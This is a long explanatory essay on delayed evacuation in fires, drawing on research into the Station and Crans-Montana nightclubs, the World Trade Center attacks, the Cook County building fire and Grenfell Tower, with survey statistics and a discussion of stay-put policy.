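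People can also film while they leave. The cameraman at the Station turned towards the exit six seconds before the first customers recognised the danger, filmed the crowd all the way out and was outside after 71 seconds. Holding up a phone may slow someone down or distract them from looking for an exit, and it may have led to deaths in Crans-Montana. But we needn't suppose that phones have changed human instincts, because people also stood and watched the first flames at the Station in 2003, when hardly anyone would have thought of filming them.

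Like the audience at the Station, guests at Le Constellation had an ordinary explanation for what they saw. Sparks near the ceiling were part of the evening's entertainment, and a small flame might have looked like something the staff would deal with.

### Dangers the guests could not see

Guests who misjudged the fire underestimated how fast it would grow, which depended on what the ceiling was made of. When NIST exposed untreated polyurethane foam to a firework like those at the Station, the foam caught fire in less than 15 seconds. Foam treated with a fire retardant didn't catch fire, and neither did wood panelling without foam. Customers can't tell the two kinds of foam apart by looking up. Proto Thema reported that two fire safety experts had told the BBC that the ceiling of Le Constellation appeared to have polyurethane foam on it. Pilloud said the fire had spread very rapidly in a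 flashover.

The people who ran the bar had more information than the guests. In 2019 the owners, Jacques and Jessica Moretti, sent their staff messages about sparklers. In one, they warned that the bar could burn down if a sparkler fell on a sofa or the floor, or if someone held it close to the foam on the ceiling. Le News' *Crans-Montana fire* (2026) reports that lawyers for victims' families say the messages prove the owners knew of the danger and accepted it. The Morettis' lawyers argue the opposite, because the couple had identified the risk and told employees how to prevent a fire. The bar still had both the foam and the sparklers six years later, when almost exactly the accident described in the message happened.

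Inspectors could have acted too. Michoud (2026) reports in *Crans-Montana* that nobody carried out a complete safety check before the bar opened in 2015, and that a former official's testimony revealed gaps in later inspections, particularly of the basement. By July 2026 prosecutors had charged 15 people with negligent homicide and with negligently causing bodily harm and a fire, as La Télé reported in *Crans-Montana* (2026). One of the 15 had chaired a local fire commission in 2015. The courts have yet to decide who was at fault, and AFP's *Ten months in, the sprawling probe into Swiss fire disaster* reports that the investigation could last several more years.

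In all three clubs, faster reactions by the guests would have helped, but other people's decisions had left them little time. Grosshandler and colleagues aimed most of their recommendations at those decisions. They wanted to ban untreated foam in all nightclubs and indoor fireworks in clubs without sprinklers, and to require a main entrance big enough for two-thirds of the people inside. They recommended that a club the size of the Station or smaller should empty within a minute and a half, and that designers should assume at least one exit will be unusable. Only a few recommendations concerned what the audience knows, including one that the organisers of any public event should tell people how to get out before the event starts.

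## The World Trade Center evacuations of 1993 and 2001

People near the stage at the Station had about 90 seconds to get out. Most people in the World Trade Center's twin towers in New York had much longer, both when a bomb exploded beneath the towers in 1993 and when hijackers flew airliners into them in 2001. Researchers later asked hundreds of survivors of each attack when they had left and why. Alarms played little part in either evacuation, so the answers mainly show how long people hesitate when they have other, very strong signs that something is wrong.

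### The 1993 bombing

At 12.18 pm on 26 February 1993, a bomb went off in a car park under the World Trade Center and killed six people. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005) describes the evacuation as background to NIST's investigation of the 2001 attacks. The explosion disabled the emergency communication systems, so staff couldn't tell people upstairs what had happened or what to do. Smoke rose through the lift shafts and stairwells. By one account, within a minute or so people on the 44th floor of the north tower could see only about 30 centimetres. About 50,000 people left the two towers, and those on the upper floors took one and a half to three hours to reach the street.

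Fahy and Proulx (1997), in *Human Behavior in the World Trade Center Evacuation*, analysed more than 400 replies to a survey about the 1993 evacuation. The survey went to about 1,600 members of the towers' fire safety teams, the employees who helped to clear each floor. Gershon, Magda and colleagues (2011), in *The World Trade Center evacuation study*, compared these results with their own for 2001. The median delay before people set off was a similar number of minutes in both years, but in 1993 some people in the north tower waited as long as four hours.

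The survey may make ordinary office workers look slower than they were. In 2001, members of the fire safety teams tended to start leaving later than their colleagues, probably because they were helping others.

Gershon and colleagues also repeat a story that firefighters in 1993 found people still at their desks six hours after the order to evacuate. This is hard to reconcile with the NIST account, in which the office floors were empty by about 4 pm, less than four hours after the explosion, and only people trapped in lifts remained.

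Fire Engineering's *Have We Learned the Evacuation Lessons?* estimates that the occupants spent a total of around 100,000 hours, or about two hours each, searching for information and a way out. That time includes the walk down crowded, smoky stairs, so it is a poor measure of how long people hesitated before leaving.

The 1993 bomb affected the north tower more than the south, which allows a rough comparison of strong and weak cues. NIST's interviewers asked people who had been through both evacuations what they did in 1993. In the north tower, 60% said they had left immediately, compared with 31% in the south. Neither tower had working announcements, so the difference probably comes from what people could feel, see and smell. Only about 60 people in each tower answered, and they were recalling a decision from many years before.

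### Large groups and familiar colleagues

Vigo, Aguirre and Wenger (1998) studied how groups affected the delay in evacuating, using a survey of 415 World Trade Center workers from the first week of May 1993, about ten weeks after the bombing. They were testing emergent norm theory, which holds that people in an unfamiliar emergency have no existing rule to follow, so they work out together what is happening and what to do. If so, larger groups and groups whose members already know one another should take longer to do this.

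The timing of people's departures fitted both predictions. The researchers also found that group size and existing relationships changed the effect of perceived danger, which the theory hadn't predicted. According to Gershon and colleagues' summary, people who saw more danger generally left sooner, but large groups of people who knew each other were slow to leave even when their members thought the danger was greater.

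This resembles the smoke-filled room experiment, in which students were less likely to act when in a group than when alone. But someone in a group of 20 colleagues has several reasons to be slow. They may need to persuade the others, wait while someone finds a coat, or look for a missing friend. They may also be reluctant to look panicked in front of people they will see again. The survey can't separate these reasons, and it's unclear whether embarrassment would be worse among colleagues or strangers.

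### What the Port Authority changed

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public agency that owned the towers, spent about $250 million on repairs and safety improvements after the bombing. It painted the handrails and stair edges with glow-in-the-dark material, gave the stairwell lights several sources of power, installed a new fire alarm system and supplied evacuation chairs for people who couldn't walk down. It also placed loudspeakers so that people could hear them in offices as well as in corridors, according to ISHN's *When disaster strikes*.

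These changes helped people get down the stairs. In 1993, one man who used a wheelchair took six hours to get out from the 69th floor. In 2001, ten people helped him leave the same floor in an evacuation chair, and he reached the street in an hour and a half. But the towers held only about a third as many people in 2001 as in 1993, so the stairs would have been less crowded even without the changes.

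The drills did less to prepare people to leave promptly. Tenants held them every six months. When the fire alarm sounded, people gathered in the central corridor near a stairwell, where the floor's safety team explained the procedures. Averill and colleagues found that 93% of those who had taken part in a drill during the previous year had learned where the nearest stairwell was, but most had not gone into it. City law at the time barred building managers and employers from requiring people to enter the stairs during a drill.

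The Port Authority had also written announcements for a phased evacuation, which empties the floors nearest a fire first. One asked people to "wait until we announce your floor number". So if people heard an alarm in 2001, walked to the corridor and waited for instructions, they were doing what the drills had taught. Some survivors described the evacuation procedure to interviewers in the same way. In Gershon's survey, only 20% said they had known what to do when an alarm sounded.

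### The north tower in 2001

At 8.46 am on 11 September 2001, the first plane hit the north tower between the 93rd and 99th floors. It destroyed every staircase in that part of the building, and nobody above the 91st floor got out. The tower collapsed 102 minutes after the impact.

Averill and colleagues interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, and also held about 225 face-to-face interviews and six focus groups. They drew the telephone sample at random from a list of people with badges for the towers, so its percentages should be within about five points of the true figures for survivors of each tower. The telephone sample is therefore much better evidence than the usual survey, which covers only the people who return a questionnaire.

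The median time to start leaving was three minutes for survivors from the 76th floor and below, and five minutes for those on floors 77 to 91, closer to the impact. About 63% first realised something was wrong because they felt the building move, and another 30% because they heard something. The table shows the main reason each person gave for leaving.

| Main reason for leaving the north tower | Share of survivors |
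|---|---|
| The building had moved | 20% |
| They were afraid or felt in danger | 20% |
| Somebody told them to leave | 14% |
| Friends or colleagues were leaving | 9% |
| They saw debris | 6% |
| They saw smoke | 5% |
| Anything else | 26% |

Less than 1% said they left because of a fire alarm. Only 8% reported alarms when they first realised something was wrong, and 14% in the period before they left, so the rest didn't necessarily ignore one. Fahy and Proulx also analysed 745 press, broadcast and online accounts by 435 survivors in a companion study for NIST, *Analysis of Published Accounts of the World Trade Center Evacuation* (2005). Only 25 of the survivors mentioned alarms, and 11 of those said they hadn't heard any. Anyone who did hear an alarm had also just felt the building lurch. The evacuation is therefore weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of alarms.

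The 2001 evacuation is much better evidence about what delays people besides the fear of looking foolish. The impact was at least as public as any alarm, so if that fear were the main thing keeping people in buildings, most of those in the tower should have headed for the stairs straight away. Many did, but half of the survivors on the lower floors took more than three minutes. Proulx's apartment residents took about as long to respond to a bell they had been told to expect.

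Even after a plane crash, people may still have been unsure whether others thought the event serious enough to justify leaving, and some may have felt embarrassed to go. But 27% of the north tower survivors believed they had started leaving before the people around them, so a good many were willing to go first, or at least remembered doing so.

### How looking for information lengthened the delay

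People in the north tower knew that something had happened, but few knew what. Staff in the lobby tried repeatedly to order an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but the impact had damaged the equipment. Nobody upstairs heard them, so people had to find out for themselves what had happened.

Two minutes after the impact, a man on the 78th floor phoned the Port Authority police to ask whether his office needed to evacuate. The officer told him to go right away. The man asked whether that meant now, asked which stairs to use, mentioned that the hallways were full of smoke, and checked again that he should leave. He had good evidence of danger before he called, and he wanted somebody to confirm it and tell him where to go.

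Others walked around looking for information. A survivor from a floor in the 70s went online, made phone calls, toured the floor with the fire warden and took photographs. This survivor, who had been in the building in 1993, wanted to wait for directions from the loudspeakers or someone in charge. On a floor in the 60s, a secretary asked whether they weren't supposed to wait for an announcement.

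According to Averill and colleagues, 28% of north tower survivors looked for more information before leaving, and 43% of those couldn't find what they wanted. Most were trying to learn what had happened, while fewer were looking for instructions to leave or stay. Seventy percent of the survivors talked to other people before leaving, though the conversation may have lasted only a few seconds.

NIST then built a statistical model to explain why some people took longer than others. In the north tower, it found this chain:

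higher floor → more signs of damage, smoke or fire → more searching for information → longer delay

People who see more smoke and damage may not leave sooner, because an unfamiliar sight raises questions. A person who sees a collapsed wall may wonder whether the stairs are still there, whether anyone is under the wall, and whether the corridor is safer than the office. They have to answer some of these questions before they can choose a route.

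A model of this kind multiplies the effects along the chain. As an invented example, suppose working on a high floor makes a person 30 percentage points more likely to see damage, seeing damage makes them 40 points more likely to look for information, and looking for information takes five minutes. Through this chain, the high floor adds an average of 0.3 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds. A high floor can also slow people in other ways, which the model must estimate separately.

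In *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, Kuligowski and Mileti applied the same approach to both towers and concluded that theories about how whole communities evacuate, for instance before a hurricane, also work for tall buildings. In the south tower, people's sense of immediate danger also affected whether they looked for information.

The model may partly be measuring the effects of delay rather than its causes, because a person who stays for ten minutes has more time to see smoke and ask questions than one who leaves after 30 seconds. In the north tower, 10% of survivors noticed smoke when they first realised something was wrong, but 35% had seen it by the time they left their floor. Part of that rise came from conditions getting worse for people who were still there.

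Damage could also slow people without making them search for information. On one floor between the 80th and the 89th, people had to dig through fallen ceiling to reach the only door. But the searching itself almost certainly took some time. Unlike the office workers whom Kuligowski and Hoskins studied, people in the north tower heard no announcements, so each person had to take time to find out what was happening.

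Kuligowski, in *Theory Building*, analysed transcripts of 245 face-to-face interviews with survivors from both towers and built a qualitative model of the period before people left. Interviews can't show how many minutes each part of that period took, but they complement the statistical work. When a questionnaire records that someone looked for information, a transcript can show how they interpreted the answer and what they did next.

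### Deciding to leave and getting ready

Gershon and colleagues surveyed 1,444 people who had evacuated the two towers. On average they took six minutes to start leaving after the first impact, and the slowest took 44. The sample included volunteers, and people answered about two years afterwards, but the average falls within the range of mean delays in NIST's random sample, which were 4.2 to 7.4 minutes depending on the tower and the floor.

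After deciding to leave, 74% did something else first. About 40% collected belongings, 33% sought out friends or colleagues, and 18% made phone calls. Smaller numbers shut down computers, waited for directions or changed their shoes.

In 2001, people in the north tower reported that they became aware of the event at 8.46 on average, decided to leave at 8.51 and started leaving at 8.52. In the south tower, each of these times was a minute later. People in both towers therefore spent about five minutes deciding to leave and about one minute getting ready. The times are rounded and rely on memory, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but deciding clearly took longer than getting ready.

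Only 49% thought at first that the event was serious and that they would have to leave immediately, while 15% thought it was minor and didn't initially consider leaving. The rest were presumably somewhere in between, where people do most of their milling.

Gershon and colleagues used odds ratios to report how various things affected the chance of a slow start. If half of one group start late, their odds of a late start are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 3 then means the other group's odds are 3 to 1, so 75% of them start late. The table shows the reported ratios as percentages, assuming that half of the people without each characteristic started late.

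| Characteristic | Odds ratio for a late start | Share starting late |
|---|---|---|
| Did two or more other things first | 3.10 | 76% |
| Saw fire just after the impact | 2.01 | 67% |
| Belonged to a fire safety team | 1.67 | 63% |
| Left in a crowd under an informal leader | 1.47 | 60% |
| Followed a group | 1.46 | 59% |
| Thought at first that the event was serious | 0.26 | 21% |

The last figure reverses the published ratio, which was 3.78 for an early start. People who quickly concluded that they were in trouble were far more likely to leave early, but those who saw fire tended to leave late, as in the NIST model. Both can be true if fire makes people more eager to leave but also gets in their way or makes them unsure where to go.

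People who followed a group tended to start leaving later, as Vigo and colleagues found in 1993. The difference is modest, and it doesn't show that people would have left sooner alone. A nervous employee who waited for the group might otherwise have stayed at their desk even longer. *Collective Behavior In the September 11, 2001 Evacuation*, a Disaster Research Center paper that draws on newspaper accounts, lists three main influences on the decision to leave: the role of leaders, people's social position and how much danger they perceived. A leader can prompt people to leave but still delay them by a few minutes while gathering the group.

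Half of Gershon's respondents said they left partly because somebody told them to. In NIST's north tower interviews, only 14% gave this reason. Much of the gap arises because NIST's table gives one reason per person, while Gershon's respondents could name several. An instruction may often be the last of several reasons rather than the main one.

### The claim that fewer than 9% left at once

In the companion study for NIST, among people whose published accounts described when they started to leave, 47% of those from the north tower and 52% of those from the south tower said they had left immediately. A figure sometimes quoted about the attacks, that fewer than 9% of survivors left at once, is much lower, and its origin is hard to trace.

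Those percentages are probably too high for the towers as a whole. Reporters looked for dramatic stories, so they probably favored people who ran for the stairs over people who finished their work first. Fahy and Proulx warn that their results describe only the people in the accounts. Still, this bias is unlikely to have turned 9% into about 50%, and in the random sample, half the north tower survivors on the lower floors had started to leave within three minutes.

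The figure could be much lower if "at once" means leaving without doing anything else first. In Gershon's survey, 26% did nothing between deciding to leave and leaving. In NIST's telephone interviews, 30% of north tower survivors left without talking to anyone. A researcher who counted every conversation, phone call and stop to collect a handbag as a delay could easily get a figure below 9%.

But that number would only show how many people did nothing else first, not how many were slow. Someone who picks up a bag and says "let's go" has done two other things first, but may still reach the stairs within 40 seconds. The median times are a better guide, and they show that people typically took more than a few seconds to leave but did not freeze at their desks.

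### Reasons for holding back

Gershon and colleagues asked people why they had been reluctant to leave. About 5% said they hadn't wanted to waste time on a false alarm, a small share given that 26% of respondents said false alarms had sounded at least monthly before the attacks. The swaying of the tower presumably made a false alarm seem unlikely, so this result shows little about how people would respond to a bell alone.

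Other answers concerned what employers might think. About 2% feared for their jobs, 2% thought their supervisor would disapprove, and 0.5% worried about losing pay. Such fears had some basis in 1977, when many people in the towers were reluctant to leave after a bomb threat because employers had docked their wages for evacuating in earlier incidents. In 2001, only 1% tried to get permission before leaving.

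Embarrassment isn't among the published answers, although it could be included in the 16% who gave some other reason. People may also not notice it in themselves, or not want to admit it on a form. Lack of information has more support as an explanation. Half of the respondents said they wouldn't have felt confident leaving without directions from fire or security staff, which they could feel without worrying about what their neighbours thought.

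### The south tower before the second impact

The second plane hit the south tower 16 minutes after the first hit the north tower. In those 16 minutes, people in the undamaged south tower had to decide whether the disaster next door was a reason to leave.

People in the two towers also had different cues. In the published accounts, those in the north tower most often mentioned the building moving, while those in the south tower most often mentioned seeing something, such as fire, smoke or debris outside the window. Someone on the far side of the building might have seen nothing. About 23% of south tower survivors in these accounts said other people had warned them, compared with 7% in the north tower.

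The timeline shows how mixed the official messages were. The announcement times are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.46 | The first plane hits the north tower |
| 8.59 | A senior Port Authority police officer radios about evacuating both towers |
| About 9.00 | The loudspeakers tell people in the south tower to return to their offices |
| 9.01 | A radio instruction calls for the evacuation of the whole complex |
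| About 9.02 | The loudspeakers tell people to leave if conditions on their floor warrant it |
| 9.03 | The second plane hits the south tower |

Staff told people over the loudspeakers to go back at about the time police were discussing their evacuation over the radio. The decision was defensible given what staff knew. They did not know a second plane was coming. The fire was in the other tower, people and debris were falling into the plaza, and emptying another building could have obstructed people escaping from the first.

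Averill and colleagues found that over 90% of the south tower's survivors had started to leave before the second impact, and over 40% were already outside. Their survey excludes the dead, who were more likely to have stayed. NIST estimates that about 7,940 people in the tower survived and 630 died, so even if none of the dead had started to leave, about 83% of everyone in the building had.

People left the undamaged building quickly, without a general order to leave and partly against instructions. That is hard to explain if people need an official signal to make leaving acceptable. They could see that the danger was real, and as more of them headed for the stairs, anyone who joined them would not stand out. Seeing others leave may have made leaving acceptable, which is what Yudkowsky expects an alarm to do.

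The announcement had some effect. In the published accounts, 96 people from the south tower said they heard it. Of these, 69 continued to leave, while 16 stayed in their offices or turned back. One survivor heard it at about the 70th floor, kept going and had reached the 67th when the plane hit.

The 16 are 17% of those who heard it. That figure surely underestimates the share who obeyed, because only survivors could be interviewed, and people who went back to the upper floors were more likely to die. There is no good way to estimate how many of those who died had turned back.

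Gershon and colleagues found that people in the south tower who heard an announcement were more likely to have started late, with an odds ratio of 1.51. They attribute this to the message that it was safe to go back to work. But the average person there had begun to leave at 8.53, several minutes before the announcement. People who were already slow were more likely to be in the building when it came, and so more likely to hear it. The announcement probably delayed some people, but the odds ratio can't show how many. (In some other tower fires, wrong instructions had much clearer effects.)

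### When the delay cost lives

For most people below the impact in the north tower, a delay of a few minutes did not affect whether they survived. They took 40 minutes on average to get out, and the tower stood for 102 minutes after it was hit. About 1,500 people in the tower died. NIST estimates that 107 of them had been below the 92nd floor, and the others had no way down, however quickly they reacted.

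People in the south tower who left early were much more likely to survive. The lowest floor the second plane hit was the 78th, and about three-quarters of the people above it had got below the impact zone before the plane arrived. Only 11 of the 630 people who died in the tower had started below the 78th floor. If the rest were roughly the quarter who hadn't got down in time, about 2,500 people started on the 78th floor or higher, and about 1,900 of them escaped the impact by leaving during the 16 minutes between the two crashes. A few people who were still at or above the impact zone also survived, at least 18 of them by using the one staircase that remained passable.

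People who spent ten minutes looking for information were therefore unharmed in one tower but could easily have died in the other, and they couldn't have known which situation they were in.

NIST also used computer models to estimate how long an undamaged tower would take to empty. The shortest times are for everyone starting at once, and the longest are for people starting at various times over ten minutes. The ranges for whole-tower evacuations also include differences between two models.

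| Simulated evacuation | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the floors nearest a fire | 4 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Whole tower, 8,800 people | 52 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Whole tower, 19,800 people | 92 minutes | 112 minutes |
| Whole tower, 25,500 people | 114 minutes | 142 minutes |

When people are slow to start leaving, clearing a few floors can take nearly three times as long. These delays matter much less in a full tower, because most people would be queuing on the stairs anyway. On the morning of the 2001 attacks, about 8,900 people were in the north tower and slightly fewer in the south. NIST estimates that if each tower had held 19,800 people, about 14,000 in total would have been unable to get out, with the same delays in starting to leave.

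## Tower fires where the instructions were wrong or contradictory

The announcement telling people in the World Trade Center's south tower to return to their offices was bad advice, but most of the survivors who heard it kept walking. Instructions had a larger effect in three other tall buildings. At an office tower in Chicago and at Grenfell Tower in London, people died after following instructions from someone in authority. In the American office fire of 2008, people who followed instructions lost time.

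### Why tall buildings tell people to wait

If everyone in a tower heads for the stairs at once, people from the burning floor may have to queue behind people who are in no danger. Firefighters also need the stairs to get up. A phased evacuation avoids this by telling everyone except the people nearest the fire to wait. It is also much quicker than emptying the whole building, as NIST's simulations of the World Trade Center showed.

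Under stay-put advice, the usual rule in British blocks of flats, residents remain at home unless fire, heat or smoke affects their own flat. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2019) explains that the advice depends on compartmentation, which means building each flat so that its walls, floor and door can hold back a fire until firefighters put it out. As early as 1962, under a British code of practice, designers were to stop assuming that everyone would leave the building in a fire. Most such blocks have no general alarm, because it would bring people out of flats where they were safer.

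American offices have a similar policy called "protect-in-place". *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* (Proulx and Reid, 2006) traces it to high-rise fires that killed many people in corridors and stairwells far from the flames. Most of those people would have lived if they had stayed where they were.

### Cook County: the wrong staircase

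At about 5 pm on Friday 17 October 2003, a fire broke out in a storage room on the 12th floor of the Cook County Administration Building in Chicago. About 250 people were still in the building. Six of them died, all in the same staircase.

The building's general fire alarm never sounded, so people depended on the loudspeakers, smoke and each other. The first announcement, at 5.03, told people to evacuate the 12th floor but apparently went out to the whole building. The building engineer then radioed instructions to clear two floors above the fire and five below, as the official plan required, but almost immediately ordered everyone out. From 5.05 a guard told people to leave by the stairs, not the lifts. Similar messages followed every 15 seconds for two hours.

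The tower had two staircases, and the announcements didn't tell people which to use. Firefighters attacked the fire from the southeast one. According to James Lee Witt Associates' *Cook County Administration Building Fire Review*, which the governor of Illinois commissioned, the attack began at about 5.16. When the firefighters opened the door to the 12th floor, heat and smoke poured into the stairs. People coming down from higher floors reported that a firefighter told them to go back up.

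They couldn't get out of the stairwell because its doors locked behind anyone who entered. One person found that the door on the 27th floor hadn't latched, wedged it open and shouted down to the others, some of whom reached it. Thirteen people didn't get out. Firefighters found them about 90 minutes after the first alarm signal reached the lobby desk, and seven survived.

About half of the people who answered Proulx and Reid's survey had tried to take a lift, against instructions. Those who used one took 5.8 minutes on average to get out, including the time before they set off, compared with 15.1 minutes for those who used the stairs. The lift users were fortunate that the lifts kept working.

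Delay also mattered. Respondents said they took five minutes on average to start leaving. Someone on the 32nd floor who left five minutes after the 5.05 announcement, and came down at Proulx and Reid's rough pace of 15 seconds a floor, would have reached the 12th floor just before 5.15. The firefighters were getting ready to open the door at about that time, and someone who had left at once would already have been well below them.

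A better announcement might still have saved lives. At 5.18 a person trapped in the southeast stairs phoned the emergency services, and the recording picked up the evacuation order in the background, so people in the stairwell could hear the loudspeakers. At 5.22 another caller, who had escaped through the 27th-floor door, said that others were still trapped. Nobody announced that this door was open. The first caller stopped responding at 5.25. The city's own investigation found that the fire department had never taken control of the public address system, the Associated Press reported in Firehouse's *Fire Department Faulted in Chicago Blaze*.

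James Lee Witt Associates blamed the deaths on four things: the lack of sprinklers, the failure to search the stairs, the opening of the 12th-floor door and the locked doors. The review lists the unchanging announcement as a lesser failure. That seems right, since people could have survived following the bad instructions if the doors had been unlocked.

### What the Chicago staff had learned

Proulx and Reid sent their questionnaire to everyone who worked in the building and got 551 replies, 89 of them from people who had been there during the fire. About 85% had taken part in a drill in the previous two years, yet only about 20% seemed to understand the phased plan. When asked to describe the procedure, three-quarters mentioned using the stairs and 3% mentioned staying put. Nearly half didn't know that the stairwell doors would lock behind them.

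The drills may have misled people about the doors. During a drill, a guard reportedly stood on a lower floor and held the door open so people could get back in. On the day of the fire, the key to the doors was in a third-floor office, and no security supervisor was on duty to fetch it.

The first announcement also gave instructions to only some of the people who heard it. Of the 36 respondents who heard the order to evacuate the 12th floor, eight left straight away although they were on other floors. The other 28 began milling, which here meant talking to colleagues or getting ready, because they had been told that something was wrong but not what to do about it. Almost everyone who heard a second message then left.

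Seeing or smelling signs of fire was still the most common reason for leaving, mentioned by about 47% of those who gave a reason. Another 31% mentioned the announcements and 27% mentioned other people, with some giving more than one reason. Jerry Lawrence, who worked on the 32nd floor, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) about smelling smoke on the way to the stairs and assuming it came from a trash fire. Lawrence began to worry only when the smoke thickened in the stairwell.

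### The 2008 office fire: told to wait, then to leave

In the office building that Kuligowski and Hoskins studied, a recording told people on the upper floors that they were safe and should wait. About 15 minutes later, a live announcement ordered everyone out. The recording then played again, and some people on the eighth floor and above heard it in the background while the live speaker was telling them to leave.

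The 375 questionnaires in the analysis came from people who chose to reply, a convenience sample, and Kuligowski and Hoskins warn against generalising from them even to the rest of the building. They used regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to explain why some people took longer than others. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

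| Factor | Change in delay (minutes) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Being on the eighth floor or above | +7.3 | Under 0.001 |
| Each waiting action, such as carrying on working | +1.6 | Under 0.001 |
| Each act of helping | +1.2 | Under 0.10 |
| Each preparation, such as fetching a coat | +0.6 | Under 0.10 |
| Each search for information | +0.2 | Not significant |
| Fire safety training | −1.4 | Under 0.10 |
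| Feeling at risk | 0.0 | Not significant |

The model starts from a delay of 3.75 minutes for a man under 36 with no disability and no training who didn't feel at risk. If he waited once and made two preparations, it predicts a delay of 3.75 + 1.56 + 2 × 0.59 = 6.5 minutes on the third floor and 13.8 minutes on the 20th.

The average delay was 10.4 minutes, with a standard deviation of 7.6 minutes, so a guess of 10.4 minutes for everyone would typically be off by about 7.6. The model, which takes into account a person's floor, actions, age and training, explains 29% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). That reduces the typical error only to about 6.4 minutes. The rest of the spread comes from things the questionnaire didn't capture, such as when a manager walked in, and from people's faulty memories.

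The instruction to wait probably accounts for most of the 7.3 minutes. People on lower floors were also more likely to see smoke, and the questionnaire didn't ask whether smoke had alerted them. The effect is only about half of the 15 minutes between the first message and the live one, so many people upstairs didn't wait for permission. Some left within two and a half minutes, while others took more than 30, long after the order to leave.

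The result for feeling at risk is surprising, because people in the World Trade Center who quickly decided that the situation was serious tended to leave early. But the questionnaire asked whether people had felt at risk at any time before entering the stairs. Those who stayed longest had the most time to become frightened, which could have hidden an effect. Among people who looked for information, those who felt at risk spent two minutes less on each search. The benefit of training is also uncertain, since the employees who attend fire training may be those who already take alarms seriously.

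In one potentially dangerous mistake, the automatic system directed people on floors five to seven to go down three floors, directing those on the fifth to the second, close to the fire. Staff at the stairwell doors told people to keep going until they were outside.

### Grenfell Tower: when the advice should have changed

The fire at Grenfell Tower in west London on 14 June 2017 killed 71 people, and a resident who had escaped died seven months later. According to a poster in the building, quoted in *Grenfell voices*, a collection of residents' accounts, people should be "initially safe" in their flats with doors and windows closed. That advice suited the original concrete tower of 1974, but a refurbishment finished in 2016 had covered it in panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily.

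| Time | Event | People out, of 297 |
|---|---|---|
| 00.54 | A resident reports a kitchen fire on the fourth floor | |
| 01.09 | The fire gets into the cladding and starts to climb | |
| 01.27 | Flames reach the roof | |
| 01.31 | The fire starts to spread to the north side | 110 |
| 01.50 | Smoke is about to fill the stairs | 168 |
| 02.35 | The control room decides to tell callers to leave | |
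| 02.47 | The incident commander withdraws the stay-put advice | |
| 08.07 | The last survivor leaves | 227 |

The inquiry concluded that commanders could and should have ordered an evacuation between 01.30 and 01.50. By 01.50, nearly an hour before the advice changed, about three-quarters of the survivors were already out. Of the 129 people still inside, 59 escaped later and 70 died.

The inquiry found that commanders had not been trained to recognise when to evacuate a tower and had no plan for evacuating Grenfell Tower. In *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54*, Apps quotes a description of the stay-put policy as "an article of faith" so strong that departing from it was unthinkable. Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who advised the inquiry, was particularly concerned that 41 minutes passed between the fire brigade declaring a major incident at 02.06 and residents being told to leave, according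 to Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*.

In *Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase 1 report published*, the Fire Brigades Union objects to the inquiry's conclusion, arguing that the cladding, fire doors, ventilation and lifts had already failed and that nobody had a plan to evacuate the building. Both sides agree there was no plan, so the question is whether an improvised evacuation order would have helped.

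An order to evacuate Grenfell Tower at 01.40 would probably have saved lives. At 15 seconds a floor, the walk from the top takes about six minutes. If the order had reached everyone at 01.40 and people had taken three minutes to set off, most of those who could manage the stairs would have been out by 01.50. Some lobbies were already full of smoke by then, and residents with disabilities would have needed help. The hardest part would have been reaching everyone, because the tower had no general alarm. Firefighters would have had to shout and knock on doors, while the control room told those who phoned. Even a partial effort would have reached some of the 129 people still inside. Inside Housing reported that the inquiry thought an evacuation by 01.50 would probably have saved "many more lives".

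### How residents decided to leave

A few days before the Grenfell Tower fire, Petra Doulova, who lived on the 20th floor, read the fire notice, decided to ignore its stay-put advice and packed a bag of documents. Guernsey Press' *Grenfell survivor ‘had decided to defy stay-put advice just before fire’* (2018) reports that she and her husband escaped down a smoky staircase.

Other residents checked conditions before acting. On the ninth floor, 16-year-old Zak Wahabi went out to see whether the way was clear, then came back for his sister and led the family out, his mother told the BBC in *Grenfell's legacy*. After seeing flashing lights, smoke and flames a floor or two below, Khalid Suleman Ahmed, on the eighth floor, looked into the corridor, found that nobody else was awake and knocked on neighbours' doors.

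Checking worked for people who did it early, but Christos Fairbarn, on the 15th floor, tried to leave three times and met thick smoke each time. In these accounts, people acted on what they saw, without an alarm and despite a public notice for everyone to stay, much as people in the south tower had done. The accounts come from survivors, so they can't show how often people made the same choice and died on the stairs.

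### English rules since Grenfell

The BBC reported that stay-put was still the policy in most high-rise buildings five years after the fire. The changes since 2017 have mainly made it easier to abandon the policy during a fire. The inquiry recommended equipment that lets firefighters send an evacuation signal to all or part of a tower, and since 2022 official guidance for England has called for such systems in new blocks of flats over 18 metres high. Under later guidance, new blocks of that height should have a second staircase from 30 September 2026. Because the guidance on both measures covers new blocks, it does little for a tower built in 1974.

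The inquiry also recommended a personal evacuation plan for every vulnerable resident. Local Government Association guidance had called such plans unrealistic. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the inquiry later asked for both that guidance and its own recommendation to be reconsidered. From 6 April 2026, the Fire Safety (Residential Evacuation Plans) (England) Regulations 2025 require those in charge of high-rise blocks to offer an individual assessment to residents who might need help to get out. Other recommendations from 2019 were still outstanding in May 2026, according to the UK government's *Progress report May 2026*.

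### When waiting is the right instruction

Whether people should wait depends on how likely the fire is to spread and on how dangerous the way out is. Let q be the chance that the fire gets out of its compartment, and r the risk of dying on the way out if it doesn't. If the fire does spread, let s be the risk of dying for those who stay and e the risk for those who leave. Waiting is safer when

(1 − q) × r > q × (s − e)

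Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving during a contained fire carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and that staying during a spreading fire adds 50 percentage points to that risk. Waiting is then safer only if fewer than about 1 fire in 5,000 spreads, so the policy of waiting needs very reliable walls. For decades British towers seemed to have them. Very few people had died in fires that spread from one flat to another, according to BBC's *Grenfell Tower*.

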